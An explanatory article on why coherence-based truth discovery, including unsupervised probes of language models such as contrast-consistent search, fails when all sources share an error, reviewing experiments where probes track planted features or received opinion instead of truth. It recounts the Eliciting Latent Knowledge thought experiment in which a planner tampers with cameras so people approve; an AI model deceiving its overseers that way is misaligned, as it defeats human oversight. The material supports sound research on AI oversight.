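# When coherence-based truth discovery fails because every source shares the same error

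## What is coherence-based truth discovery, and what is a shared error?

Coherence-based truth discovery is any method that picks out true answers by how well they fit or predict one another, without using an answer key. A newspaper editor who runs a story once several witnesses tell it the same way is using a crude version. Computer scientists have built more careful versions, first for merging databases that contradict each other and more recently for language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions. All of these methods assume that sources tend to make different mistakes. When sources make the same mistake, their agreement points towards that mistake instead of the truth.

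In this small example, three sources answer five yes-no questions. A source is anything that reports on a claim, such as a person, a document, an instrument, a language model or a single answer sampled from one. The example has two versions, one for each situation, and every source gets four of the five questions right in both.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
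| *Scattered mistakes* | | | | | |
| Source X | No (wrong) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Source Y | Yes | No | No (wrong) | No | Yes |
| Source Z | Yes | No | Yes | No | No (wrong) |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *The same mistake* | | | | | |
| Sources X, Y and Z | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes |

The scattered mistakes are random errors, which vary from source to source. Two correct answers outvote each of them, so the majority scores five out of five, although no single source did. The mistake on Q4 is a shared error, a false claim that the sources agree on because something they have in common produced it, such as a textbook they all used. On Q4, the majority does no better than any one source.

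Someone who could not see the true answers would probably trust the wrong set, because the sources disagree on three questions in the scattered version and on none in the other. A better way of combining the answers would not help with Q4. If the true answer were yes, three perfect sources would have produced exactly the same fifteen entries. A method that uses only those entries must return the same verdict whether the true answer is yes or no, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

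When sources disagree, weighting them by reliability can give better answers than a majority vote. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews methods that estimate the answers and the reliability of the sources together. These methods usually start by trusting all sources equally and picking the best-supported value for each item. They then give more weight to the sources that supplied those values, and repeat both steps until the answers settle. In the survey's example, three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them list Barack Obama as born in Kenya, so a majority vote returns Kenya. The weighted method returns Hawaii because the one source that gives that answer has a good record on other items.

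The example has only six items, and Hawaii's narrow win over Kenya depends on how the method weights the sources. The source that gives Hawaii agrees with the majority on four of the five items that have one, and so does one of the two sources that give Kenya. The other Kenya source agrees on two. If the weights were simply proportional to these counts, Kenya would still win. Hawaii wins if, for instance, the method counts the weakest source's support against an answer because that source is wrong more often than right. Li and colleagues describe work that gives bad sources negative weight.

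When every source agrees on an item, reweighting the sources cannot change the result. Li and colleagues note that nearly all the methods simply return the agreed value, and that it may be safe to delete such items beforehand because unanimity does little to separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. Deleting them is sensible if sources report independently, as many of the methods assume, so that true reports tend to match and false ones tend to differ. A shared error breaks this assumption, and deleting the item then hides the error. How much evidence agreement provides in that case depends on how strongly the sources' errors are correlated.

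### Coherence inside a model

People can look for coherence among documents, and the same problem arises with instruments that measure the same quantity. They can also look for it in the output of AI systems, by asking one model the same question twenty times, or several models once each, and keeping the most common answer. The newest place to look is inside a single model.

Developers train a language model on a corpus, or body of text. As the model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the sentence. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as truth, from the activations. Researchers usually fit a probe to labelled examples, but Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted one without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search,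 looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used labels that the model itself generates. Their algorithm searches for a way to label a whole dataset so that the model can predict each label from all the others and few labels contradict each other. For example, two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same sum as correct.

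These methods are meant to find latent knowledge, which is information that a model encodes internally, whether or not it appears in the model's output. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge" as shorthand for information about the real world in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

A language model can output claims that it does not encode as true, for example during role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. The model then took on the assigned identity in 98% of its test answers. The researchers used a probe fitted to 1,600 labelled statements to measure how the model encoded false claims that the persona would have accepted, such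 as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, the training moved these claims up by only 0.05.

The separation does not always hold. Fine-tuning that induced harmful behaviour well beyond its training examples moved falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track a related property instead, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text. This matters for shared errors because a falsehood that everyone repeats is both coherent and likely to appear.

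### Why do without an answer key?

The obvious alternative is to train the model on answers that people have marked. Burns and colleagues expected two problems with this. A model that learns to imitate people will copy their errors, and a model that learns to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They did not expect larger models to solve these problems, because the problems come from what the training rewards rather than from what the model can do.

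*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the worry about raters with a thought experiment. A model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. People see nothing wrong in the footage and approve. They would change their minds if they knew about the tampering, which the prediction model encodes but the footage doesn't show.

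Wen and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on a real task, deciding which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test examples. The model reached 80% with labels from the coherence algorithm, the same as with the correct labels, but scored well below that when prompted with the annotators' labels. They could report the 80% only because the dataset recorded who had written each post. People most want such a method for very capable models whose answers nobody can check, and in those cases there is no such record.

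### Where the correct answer might be

Whether coherence-based truth discovery can expose a falsehood depends on where, if anywhere, the correct answer is. In case A, people and texts are wrong but the model encodes the right answer. In case B, the texts conflict and the better ones are right. In case C, the texts and the model are both wrong.

One claim for case A is that a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye, shows whether the patient is male or female. Specialists had no reason to believe it. *Learning from small data* lists sex among the attributes that people had thought were absent from retinal images or impossible to detect in them, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists cannot identify sex from these images better than chance. Yet one neural network, trained on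 about 1.8 million images, scored 0.97 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, which means that it would correctly rank a pair of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, about 97 times in 100.

Models from smaller projects are less accurate but still far better than the doctors. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians who wrote no code trained a model on 84,743 photographs. It was right 86.5% of the time in internal validation and 78.6% on 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre. All these networks learned from the patients' recorded sex, so the results show that a network can encode something experts cannot see in the same picture, but they are not evidence that anyone could have extracted it without labels.

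For case B, the claim can be that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. Some texts place his birth in Kenya, but the more reliable ones do not. A model trained on both may well have learned which kind to rely on and still repeat the false claim when a prompt leans toward it. The same can happen in science, where retracted papers continue to circulate alongside their retractions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes an example in which a recent open model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, answers confidently from invalidated findings without properly accounting for the later corrections. This single example shows only the model's output, so it leaves open whether the model also encodes the correction. If it does, elicitation could repair the failure.

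In cases A and B, there is something to elicit. Case C is different, as the number of human chromosomes illustrates. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, the cell biologist Painter concluded in the early 1920s that human cells have 48 chromosomes. At least 40 studies confirmed the figure over the next 33 years, until Tjio and Levan showed in 1956 that the number is 46.

A perfect probe of a language model whose corpus ends in 1955 would return 48 as the number of human chromosomes, because that is what the model encodes. Asking the model a hundred times, or asking a second model trained on the same libraries, would give the same answer. The corpus might still contain a clue. Painter noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46, so the model could encode evidence against its own answer. Using that evidence would require inferring that clear cells deserve more trust than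 blurred ones, however many blurred ones there are, and a probe that reads out a stored answer doesn't make that inference. A method that scores reports by how well they fit the rest would tend to mark Painter's remark as an outlier.

Researchers have begun to build models in roughly this position. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, built partly to find out whether such a model can arrive at discoveries made after its texts end. The early results are modest. Given a few example programs in Python, a language invented decades after the cutoff, their models have so far produced correct solutions only as single lines or small changes to the examples.

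A model like this may also give a right answer because text from after its cutoff leaked into its training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, which reached it through documents that were misdated or annotated later. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such leaks in TypewriterLM, a model half that size with an earlier cutoff. Its leakiest version correctly described and dated 0.1% of the events they asked about from after the cutoff. The same version managed only 6.2% of the events from before the cutoff, so its poor recall may hide other leaks. They traced one leak, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of a serial that had started before 1913.

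Even without a leak, a model can produce a true sentence by accident. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a very small model on general English stripped of modern astronomy, then trained a copy of it further on astronomical works from before Copernicus. In 3.3% of its 1,680 continuations, the copy plainly asserted that the Earth moves, compared with 4.2% for the original model. De Bernardis attributes these sentences to recombination of learned patterns, assuming the filtering worked. About 94% of all the output was only partly coherent, and one assertion that the Earth turns on its axis appears in a confused passage about Saturn and the zodiac. Such a sentence is not a stored answer, and nothing in the model's other output would identify it as true.

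Cases A and C can look identical from the outside. In both, people and texts agree on something false, and it is unclear whether the model encodes anything better. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think they know. Suppose a label-free probe had contradicted the forty chromosome papers in 1955. It might have found latent knowledge, or picked up some other property of the text that happened to divide the statements differently. If the probe had agreed with the papers, that would not have confirmed their number, because the model had learned it from them.

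## How does contrast-consistent search work, and why does its loss not single out truth?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model besides truth would follow this rule. If they were right, a probe trained only on this rule would probably detect truth.

### From questions to a probe

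The input is a list of yes-no questions without their answers. The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, to form a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the two answers can be "positive" and "negative". The yes version is usually written x⁺ and the no version x⁻.

The researcher then records the model's activations at each text's last token, which is the final word or piece of a word. These activations represent each text as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The model does not change at any stage.

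One text in each pair ends in yes and the other in no, and one is true and the other false. A probe could therefore follow the negation rule perfectly by ignoring the questions and giving every yes text a probability of 1 and every no text a probability of 0. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalised the two groups separately. They subtracted the average activation of all the yes texts from the activation of each yes text, and did the same for the no texts, so that the groups no longer formed two clusters.

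The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the output p(x) stands for the probability that text x is true. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs miss the goal. For each question, the loss in CCS is the sum of two terms:

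consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, so it discourages the probe from marking both versions true or both false. But a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for every text also has zero consistency loss. The confidence loss rules this out by requiring at least one output in each pair to be close to zero. On its own, the confidence loss would allow an equally useless probe that outputs zero for everything. Both losses are zero only if one version gets 1 and the other gets 0.

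After training, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) are two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes. They seldom match exactly, so CCS averages them and answers yes if the average is above 0.5. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, and the average is 0.85.

### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS in December 2022 on six language models and ten datasets, including film and product reviews, topic labels, story endings and questions about a passage. They drew 1,000 examples each from most of the datasets, trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They compared CCS with the model's own answers, after adjusting the threshold so that the answers split evenly between the two options, and with a probe trained on the correct labels, which they treated as a ceiling on accuracy.

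| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain of four points excludes the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the gain comes from T5. Across the other four models, CCS beat the models' own answers by just under two points on average.

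In another test, closer to the purpose of the method, the researchers put a string of absurd answers before each question, including one that telescopes work by using beams from the eye. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers hoped that the model was imitating the false answers while still encoding the right ones. However, a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd prefix may just have confused the model. The absurd answers barely affected most of the other models.

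They also ran CCS on a version of DeBERTa in a set-up where the model's output should carry little information about the answer. CCS classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the output. This is decent evidence that a probe can recover information that the output does not show well.

None of these experiments directly tests the case of shared errors, because the answer most people would give is nearly always correct in datasets like these. A probe that tracked common opinion would therefore score about as well as one that tracked truth.

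### Any set of answers can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about the loss in December 2023. Their first theorem covers any rule h that assigns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to each question. The rule could be the correct answers, the answers in a 1955 textbook or a series of coin tosses. Define a probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h for each question. Then:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

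confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero

Both terms are squares, so neither can be negative, and this probe has the lowest possible loss. Its averaged answer is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. So for every possible set of answers, some probe gives exactly those answers and has the lowest possible loss.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the function that squeezes its total into that range never reaches either end. The second theorem therefore covers probes with any loss. For any chosen questions, replacing each of the probe's two outputs with one minus its value flips the answers to those questions and leaves the other answers and the loss unchanged. Doing this wherever the probe disagrees with some other set of answers turns it into a probe for that set.

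The replacement leaves the consistency loss unchanged, because that loss is the square of p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 and the replacement only changes the sign of that quantity. The confidence loss needs a small modification to have the same property. Its original form squares the smaller of the two outputs, so it measures closeness to 0 but not to 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.04, but the flipped pair, 0.1 and 0.8, gives 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues instead squared the smallest of four numbers, p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.01 in both cases. The original form favours some probes over others only because it assigns a lower loss to outputs near 0, which has nothing to do with truth.

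Suppose someone applies CCS to five questions, using a model whose training text ends in 1955, when biologists agreed that human cells have 48 chromosomes.

1. Is the heart a muscle?
2. Do spiders have six legs?
3. Does ice float on water?
4. Do human cells normally have 46 chromosomes?
5. Is the Moon larger than the Earth?

The true labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The consensus labels are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, which are wrong on the fourth question. One probe gives the true labels and another gives the consensus labels. For each question, each probe outputs 0.95 for the version it marks true and 0.05 for the other.

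| Question | True label | p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss | Consensus label | p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 |

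On every question the outputs sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. The smaller output is always 0.05, so the confidence loss is 0.05², or 0.0025. The original and repaired forms of the loss give the same numbers here. The other 30 ways of labelling the five questions also have a total loss of 0.0025.

The loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each question, and no term connects the answer about chromosomes to the answer about spiders. The loss can detect only a conflict between a statement and its negation. Biologists in 1955 had no such conflict, since they accepted that the chromosome number was 48 and denied that it was 46.

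### What has to come from outside

One of those 30 other labellings is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which gets every question wrong. It has the same loss as the true labels, so CCS can at best sort statements into two groups, and a separate step must decide which group is true. Burns and colleagues did not settle this when they scored the method. They computed the accuracy on each test set with each group taken as the true one, and kept the higher figure. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which tests CCS among other probes, also treats this choice as a separate step for methods that use no labels.

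Choosing the better sign takes only one bit of information from the answer key, but it means that no probe can score below 50% and a useless one will usually score somewhat above it. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reported that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Trained CCS probes did better, and one of the method's creators replied that going from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth. That is fair, but 75% is still the right baseline for comparison.

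Burns and colleagues suggested a way to find the sign without labels, provided that the model can evaluate compound statements. Suppose the probe puts "the heart is a muscle" and "spiders have six legs" in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that contains this joined statement is the false group.

This would rule out the labelling that gets everything wrong, but it would not expose the error about chromosomes. The consensus labels mark "the heart is a muscle" true and "human cells have 46 chromosomes" false, so they also mark "the heart is a muscle and human cells have 46 chromosomes" false, as the rule for "and" requires. Compound statements can be labelled without contradiction whatever the answers to the logically unrelated questions they combine. More logical rules could expose the error only if the list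 included other statements that bear on the chromosome count, and if the consensus had got some of those right.

The original experiments also had a less obvious outside input, because Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each of the two answers was correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without this balance.

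The normalisation step may be one reason. Suppose that along some direction the model places true texts at +1 and false texts at −1. If half the correct answers are yes, the texts ending in yes average zero, and subtracting the average changes nothing. If 90% of the correct answers are yes, those texts average +0.8, and subtracting that leaves the true ones at +0.2 and the false ones at −1.8. If every correct answer were yes, the normalisation would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the yes and no endings.

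Without an answer key, we cannot check whether the questions are balanced. Rewording a random half in the negative would roughly balance them, but would also make negation another feature the probe might pick up.

### What breaks the tie

The theorems prove that a probe with a perfect or unchanged loss exists for every set of answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that training may never find most of these probes, and that a linear probe may be unable to express them. A linear probe uses the same weights for every question, so it can give the consensus answers to new questions only if the model's activations contain a direction that separates texts agreeing with the consensus from texts contradicting it, and no such direction exists for answers set by coin toss.

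The feature also has to change between the two versions of a question. The topic stays the same, because both chromosome texts are about biology. A probe could use the topic only if the model encoded it in combination with the ending, so that "biology and yes" fell on the same side as "not biology and no". This is presumably why Burns and colleagues expected few features besides truth to meet the requirements.

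Agreement with received opinion is a more serious rival, because it changes between the yes and no versions of a question, as truth does. In 1955, textbooks contradicted the answer "Yes" to "Do human cells have 46 chromosomes?" and agreed with "No". A model is also likely to encode received opinion, because knowing it helps predict what people write. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument about the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. They expect such beliefs to satisfy any further consistency rules that researchers might add.

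When a model's activations contain many more numbers per text than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of the training questions, including a random one that is worthless on new questions. GPT-J's activations contain 4,096 numbers per text, while 600 training questions in a single wording make only 1,200 texts. Burns and colleagues made this less likely by training on about nine wordings of each question.

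Roger nevertheless found severe overfitting, in which a probe fits its training examples much better than new ones. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of 0.2, and some trained probes had a higher loss than that on the test questions. They often gave high probabilities to both versions of a question. Their answers could still be right, because the averaging step picks whichever version scores higher. With outputs of 0.95 for yes and 0.90 for no, the average is 0.525 and the answer is yes, although the two probabilities sum to 1.85 instead of 1. So the probes had learned something relevant to the answers without learning to satisfy the rule that was supposed to identify truth.

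After finding a first probe, Roger also searched for more, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. The paper's co-author answered that 20 directions may not matter if they all sort statements into the same two groups. But probes that agree on film reviews could still disagree on the few questions where people are wrong, which are the ones people would want the method for.

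### How much the consistency loss contributes

Methods without the negation rule do nearly as well as CCS, which suggests that the rule isn't what leads CCS to truth. Burns and colleagues tested one such method in their own paper. For each question, they subtracted the activations of the no version from those of the yes version. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, and split the questions into two groups along that direction. This method averaged 69.2% accuracy across the five models, against 71.2% for CCS. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the points form two clumps, reached 69.8%.

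Emmons drew attention to these figures in 2023. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the simpler methods are 97% to 98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that much of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss. These percentages slightly overstate how close PCA comes to CCS, because guessing already scores 50%. PCA achieves about 91% of CCS's improvement over guessing. Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments, where CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods of equal accuracy would.

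PCA is less unrelated to CCS than it looks, however. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, repeat an observation by Belrose and colleagues about the quantity that PCA maximises. If A is the score of the yes version along some direction and B is the score of the no version, then:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The first two terms are large when scores spread far from the average, much as the confidence loss favours extreme outputs. The last term adds to the total when A and B move in opposite directions, much as the consistency loss favours outputs that sum to one. PCA also uses a form of consistency, so its good results do not prove that consistency is useless.

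Schouten and Bloem tested the two loss terms separately on Llama 2 7B, using five datasets where CCS works well. With both terms, accuracy ranged from 87% to 100%. With the confidence loss alone it was still 81% to 100%, but with the consistency loss alone it fell to between 60% and 70%.

One explanation is that a probe can achieve a low consistency loss by using a direction along which the activations hardly vary, since all its outputs are then near 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation. In a set of contrast pairs, the largest variation often comes from the difference between the two versions in each pair, which the researcher has arranged to be a difference in truth.

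They also found cases where CCS did much better than PCA. When they read the activations at the full stop after the answer, rather than at the answer itself, PCA dropped to between 51% and 56% on three of their nine datasets, while the median CCS run scored between 92% and 98%. The information was still there, but in the second or fourth strongest direction of variation, which gave 92% to 97%, rather than in the strongest. Emmons's observation therefore holds for the original experiments but not for every set-up.

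Even there, the advantage was in finding a feature that reverses between a statement and its negation, and both truth and received opinion do that. If a model encodes both, which one the probe finds depends largely on which varies more strongly in the model's activations, and the loss gives no reason to expect that to be truth. Farquhar and colleagues then tested this by planting competing features in the text and checking which ones the probes picked up.

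## What do unsupervised probes find when truth is not the most prominent feature?

Farquhar and colleagues started with the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest. They then trained 50 CCS probes, differing only in their random starting weights, on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

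The probes did well on the original reviews, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead detected the added word perfectly. PCA and k-means, a method that sorts points into clusters, also picked up the word. The activations still carried the sentiment of the reviews, but less prominently than the word.

Few real datasets contain a feature that blatant, so the second experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it gave her verdict, positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately but were poor at predicting whether the review itself was positive or negative. With a model further trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times in emphatic terms.

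This does not prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that "positive" or "negative" appears twice in each text, once as Alice's verdict and once as the answer. A probe that only checked whether the two words matched would give the same results.

In the third experiment, the task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice answered correctly, except on texts about companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. The probes then had to classify new texts that Alice had not labeled. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers.

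This experiment comes closest to a shared error, because the false view is a pattern across examples rather than a word in the text. Its result is also the least secure, because CCS stayed accurate when *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on three other models.

### Negation and wording

Probes can also fail when nobody has planted a competing feature. In 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann fitted probes to LLaMA 30B using labelled statements about subjects such as cities and animals. They tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than guessing, so they had probably learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones.

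Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The probes reached a low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and the scoring method makes 50% the minimum. The probabilities they assigned to a sentence and its negation summed to nearly 1, as the loss requires, but they tracked something other than truth. The experiment used one model, so it is weak evidence about models in general, but it shows that the theoretical problem with the CCS loss can occur in practice.

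The wording of the prompt matters as well. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their plain prompt gave worse results on Chinchilla than prompts with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on the model Mistral-7B, using claims that often play on misconceptions:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instruction | Instruction addressed to a professor |
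|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Probe with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The probe trained on labels did equally well with all three prompts, so the plain prompt left the information in the activations but made it harder to find without labels. Someone without labels could not tell which prompt worked best. A warning about myths also helps only if the model encodes which claims are myths.

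### An attempted repair

The word "Banana" appears in both versions of a question, so it seems odd that it can mislead a probe that looks for differences between them. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also encode combinations of features, such as the added word together with the answer. Suppose that this combination places texts at the following points along some direction:

| | Answer "positive" | Answer "negative" |
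|---|---|---|
| Banana | +3 | −3 |
| Shed | −3 | +3 |

The feature averages zero over the "positive" texts in the dataset, so the normalisation in CCS subtracts nothing. The feature then reverses between the two versions of every question, as truth does.

The repair, cluster normalisation, starts by averaging the activations of each question's two versions. Truth should cancel out of this average, because one version is true and the other false, but the added word remains. An algorithm groups similar averages into clusters, and the researcher normalises the activations separately within each cluster. In the Banana cluster, the "positive" texts average +3 and the "negative" ones −3, so subtracting those averages removes the distraction. The difference between true and false texts remains if each cluster contains about as many positive reviews as negative ones.

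On Mistral-7B, this repair raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% in the random-word experiment, and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but PCA rose only from 68% to 69%. Laurito and colleagues found that her opinion affected the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The repair made almost no difference in the test of different prompts.

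### Professors, politics and toxic comments

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) introduced more realistic tests. Besides CCS and PCA, it tested bootstrapped prompting, which puts a model's own answers back into the prompt as examples and repeats this several times. Bootstrapped prompting often produces labels about as accurate as those from the coherence algorithm of Wen and colleagues, with much less compute.

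One test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The prompt said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. Most lost less than five points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than two when the tense changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that more salient features, meaning those that stand out more strongly in the activations, do more harm. Cluster normalisation did not noticeably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

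Another test used a distracting feature that was already in the data, the political leaning of statements from a fact-checking site. The researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct. Accuracy was unrelated to leaning, but every method except ensembles of PCA probes sorted the statements more by leaning than by accuracy. This may partly reflect a limit of the model rather than the methods, since a model with 8 billion parameters may encode little about the accuracy of obscure political claims.

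That explanation does not work as well for the third test, which used comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for explicit content, or better. Whether a comment is explicit is usually plain from the text. Wen and colleagues had shown an extreme form of this problem. Their algorithm could not discover that they preferred poems mentioning the sun, because nothing connects the sun with a poem's quality.

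Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, since one of them might track truth even if truth was not the most prominent feature. One version weighted the probes by their agreement with the rest of the ensemble, which is another use of coherence. The second remedy added labels from an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. The researchers used these labels either to help train a CCS probe or to choose which probes in an ensemble to trust. Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably. For example, PCA ensembles avoided the political distraction but not the toxicity one.

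The researchers also varied the share of correct solutions in the mathematics training data. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution was correct, as the argument about normalisation predicts. But when every solution was wrong, both methods did about as well as with balanced data, or better. The argument predicts failure in that case too, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Rebalancing the data with rough labels from the model itself might help, but a salient feature could distort those labels too.

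Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct answers. They warn that where people most need such methods, a failure could go undetected until it caused serious harm. For example, someone might use a probe to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. If the probe tracked something other than truth, its output could still look orderly.

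### Questions without a definite answer

A method that looks for truth should also register when there is no answer to find. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions that nobody could mark as correct or incorrect, and ran the methods on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and put the opinions in the middle. They measured this as:

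relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

G and P are the scores on mathematics and politics, and μG and μP are their averages. The measure approaches 1 when the political scores cluster around the mathematics average, and equals 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method that used no labels for the task scored below 0.6. If the two averages are equal, a score of 0.6 means the mathematics scores are only about 22% more spread out than the political ones.

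CCS had largely learned to separate mathematics from politics, a distinction that would not arise in a more natural dataset. The failure of bootstrapped prompting is more worrying. It ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, so its labels followed a coherent point of view rather than the truth.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested the same problem more cleanly on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned whether these were true. Several common probes, fitted only to true and false statements, often confidently labeled the invented statements true or false, even though the probes could abstain.

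A probe also trained on "neither" statements did better. It found separate directions for truth and falsehood that were far from opposite, which suggests that models do not represent all statements on a single scale from false to true. But the "neither" statements used invented names as a stand-in for missing knowledge, so the probe may have partly learned to recognize made-up names.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not test CCS, but CCS has a similar weakness. Its confidence loss penalises outputs of 0.5, which would indicate ignorance, so training pushes the probe towards a firm answer whether or not the model encodes one.

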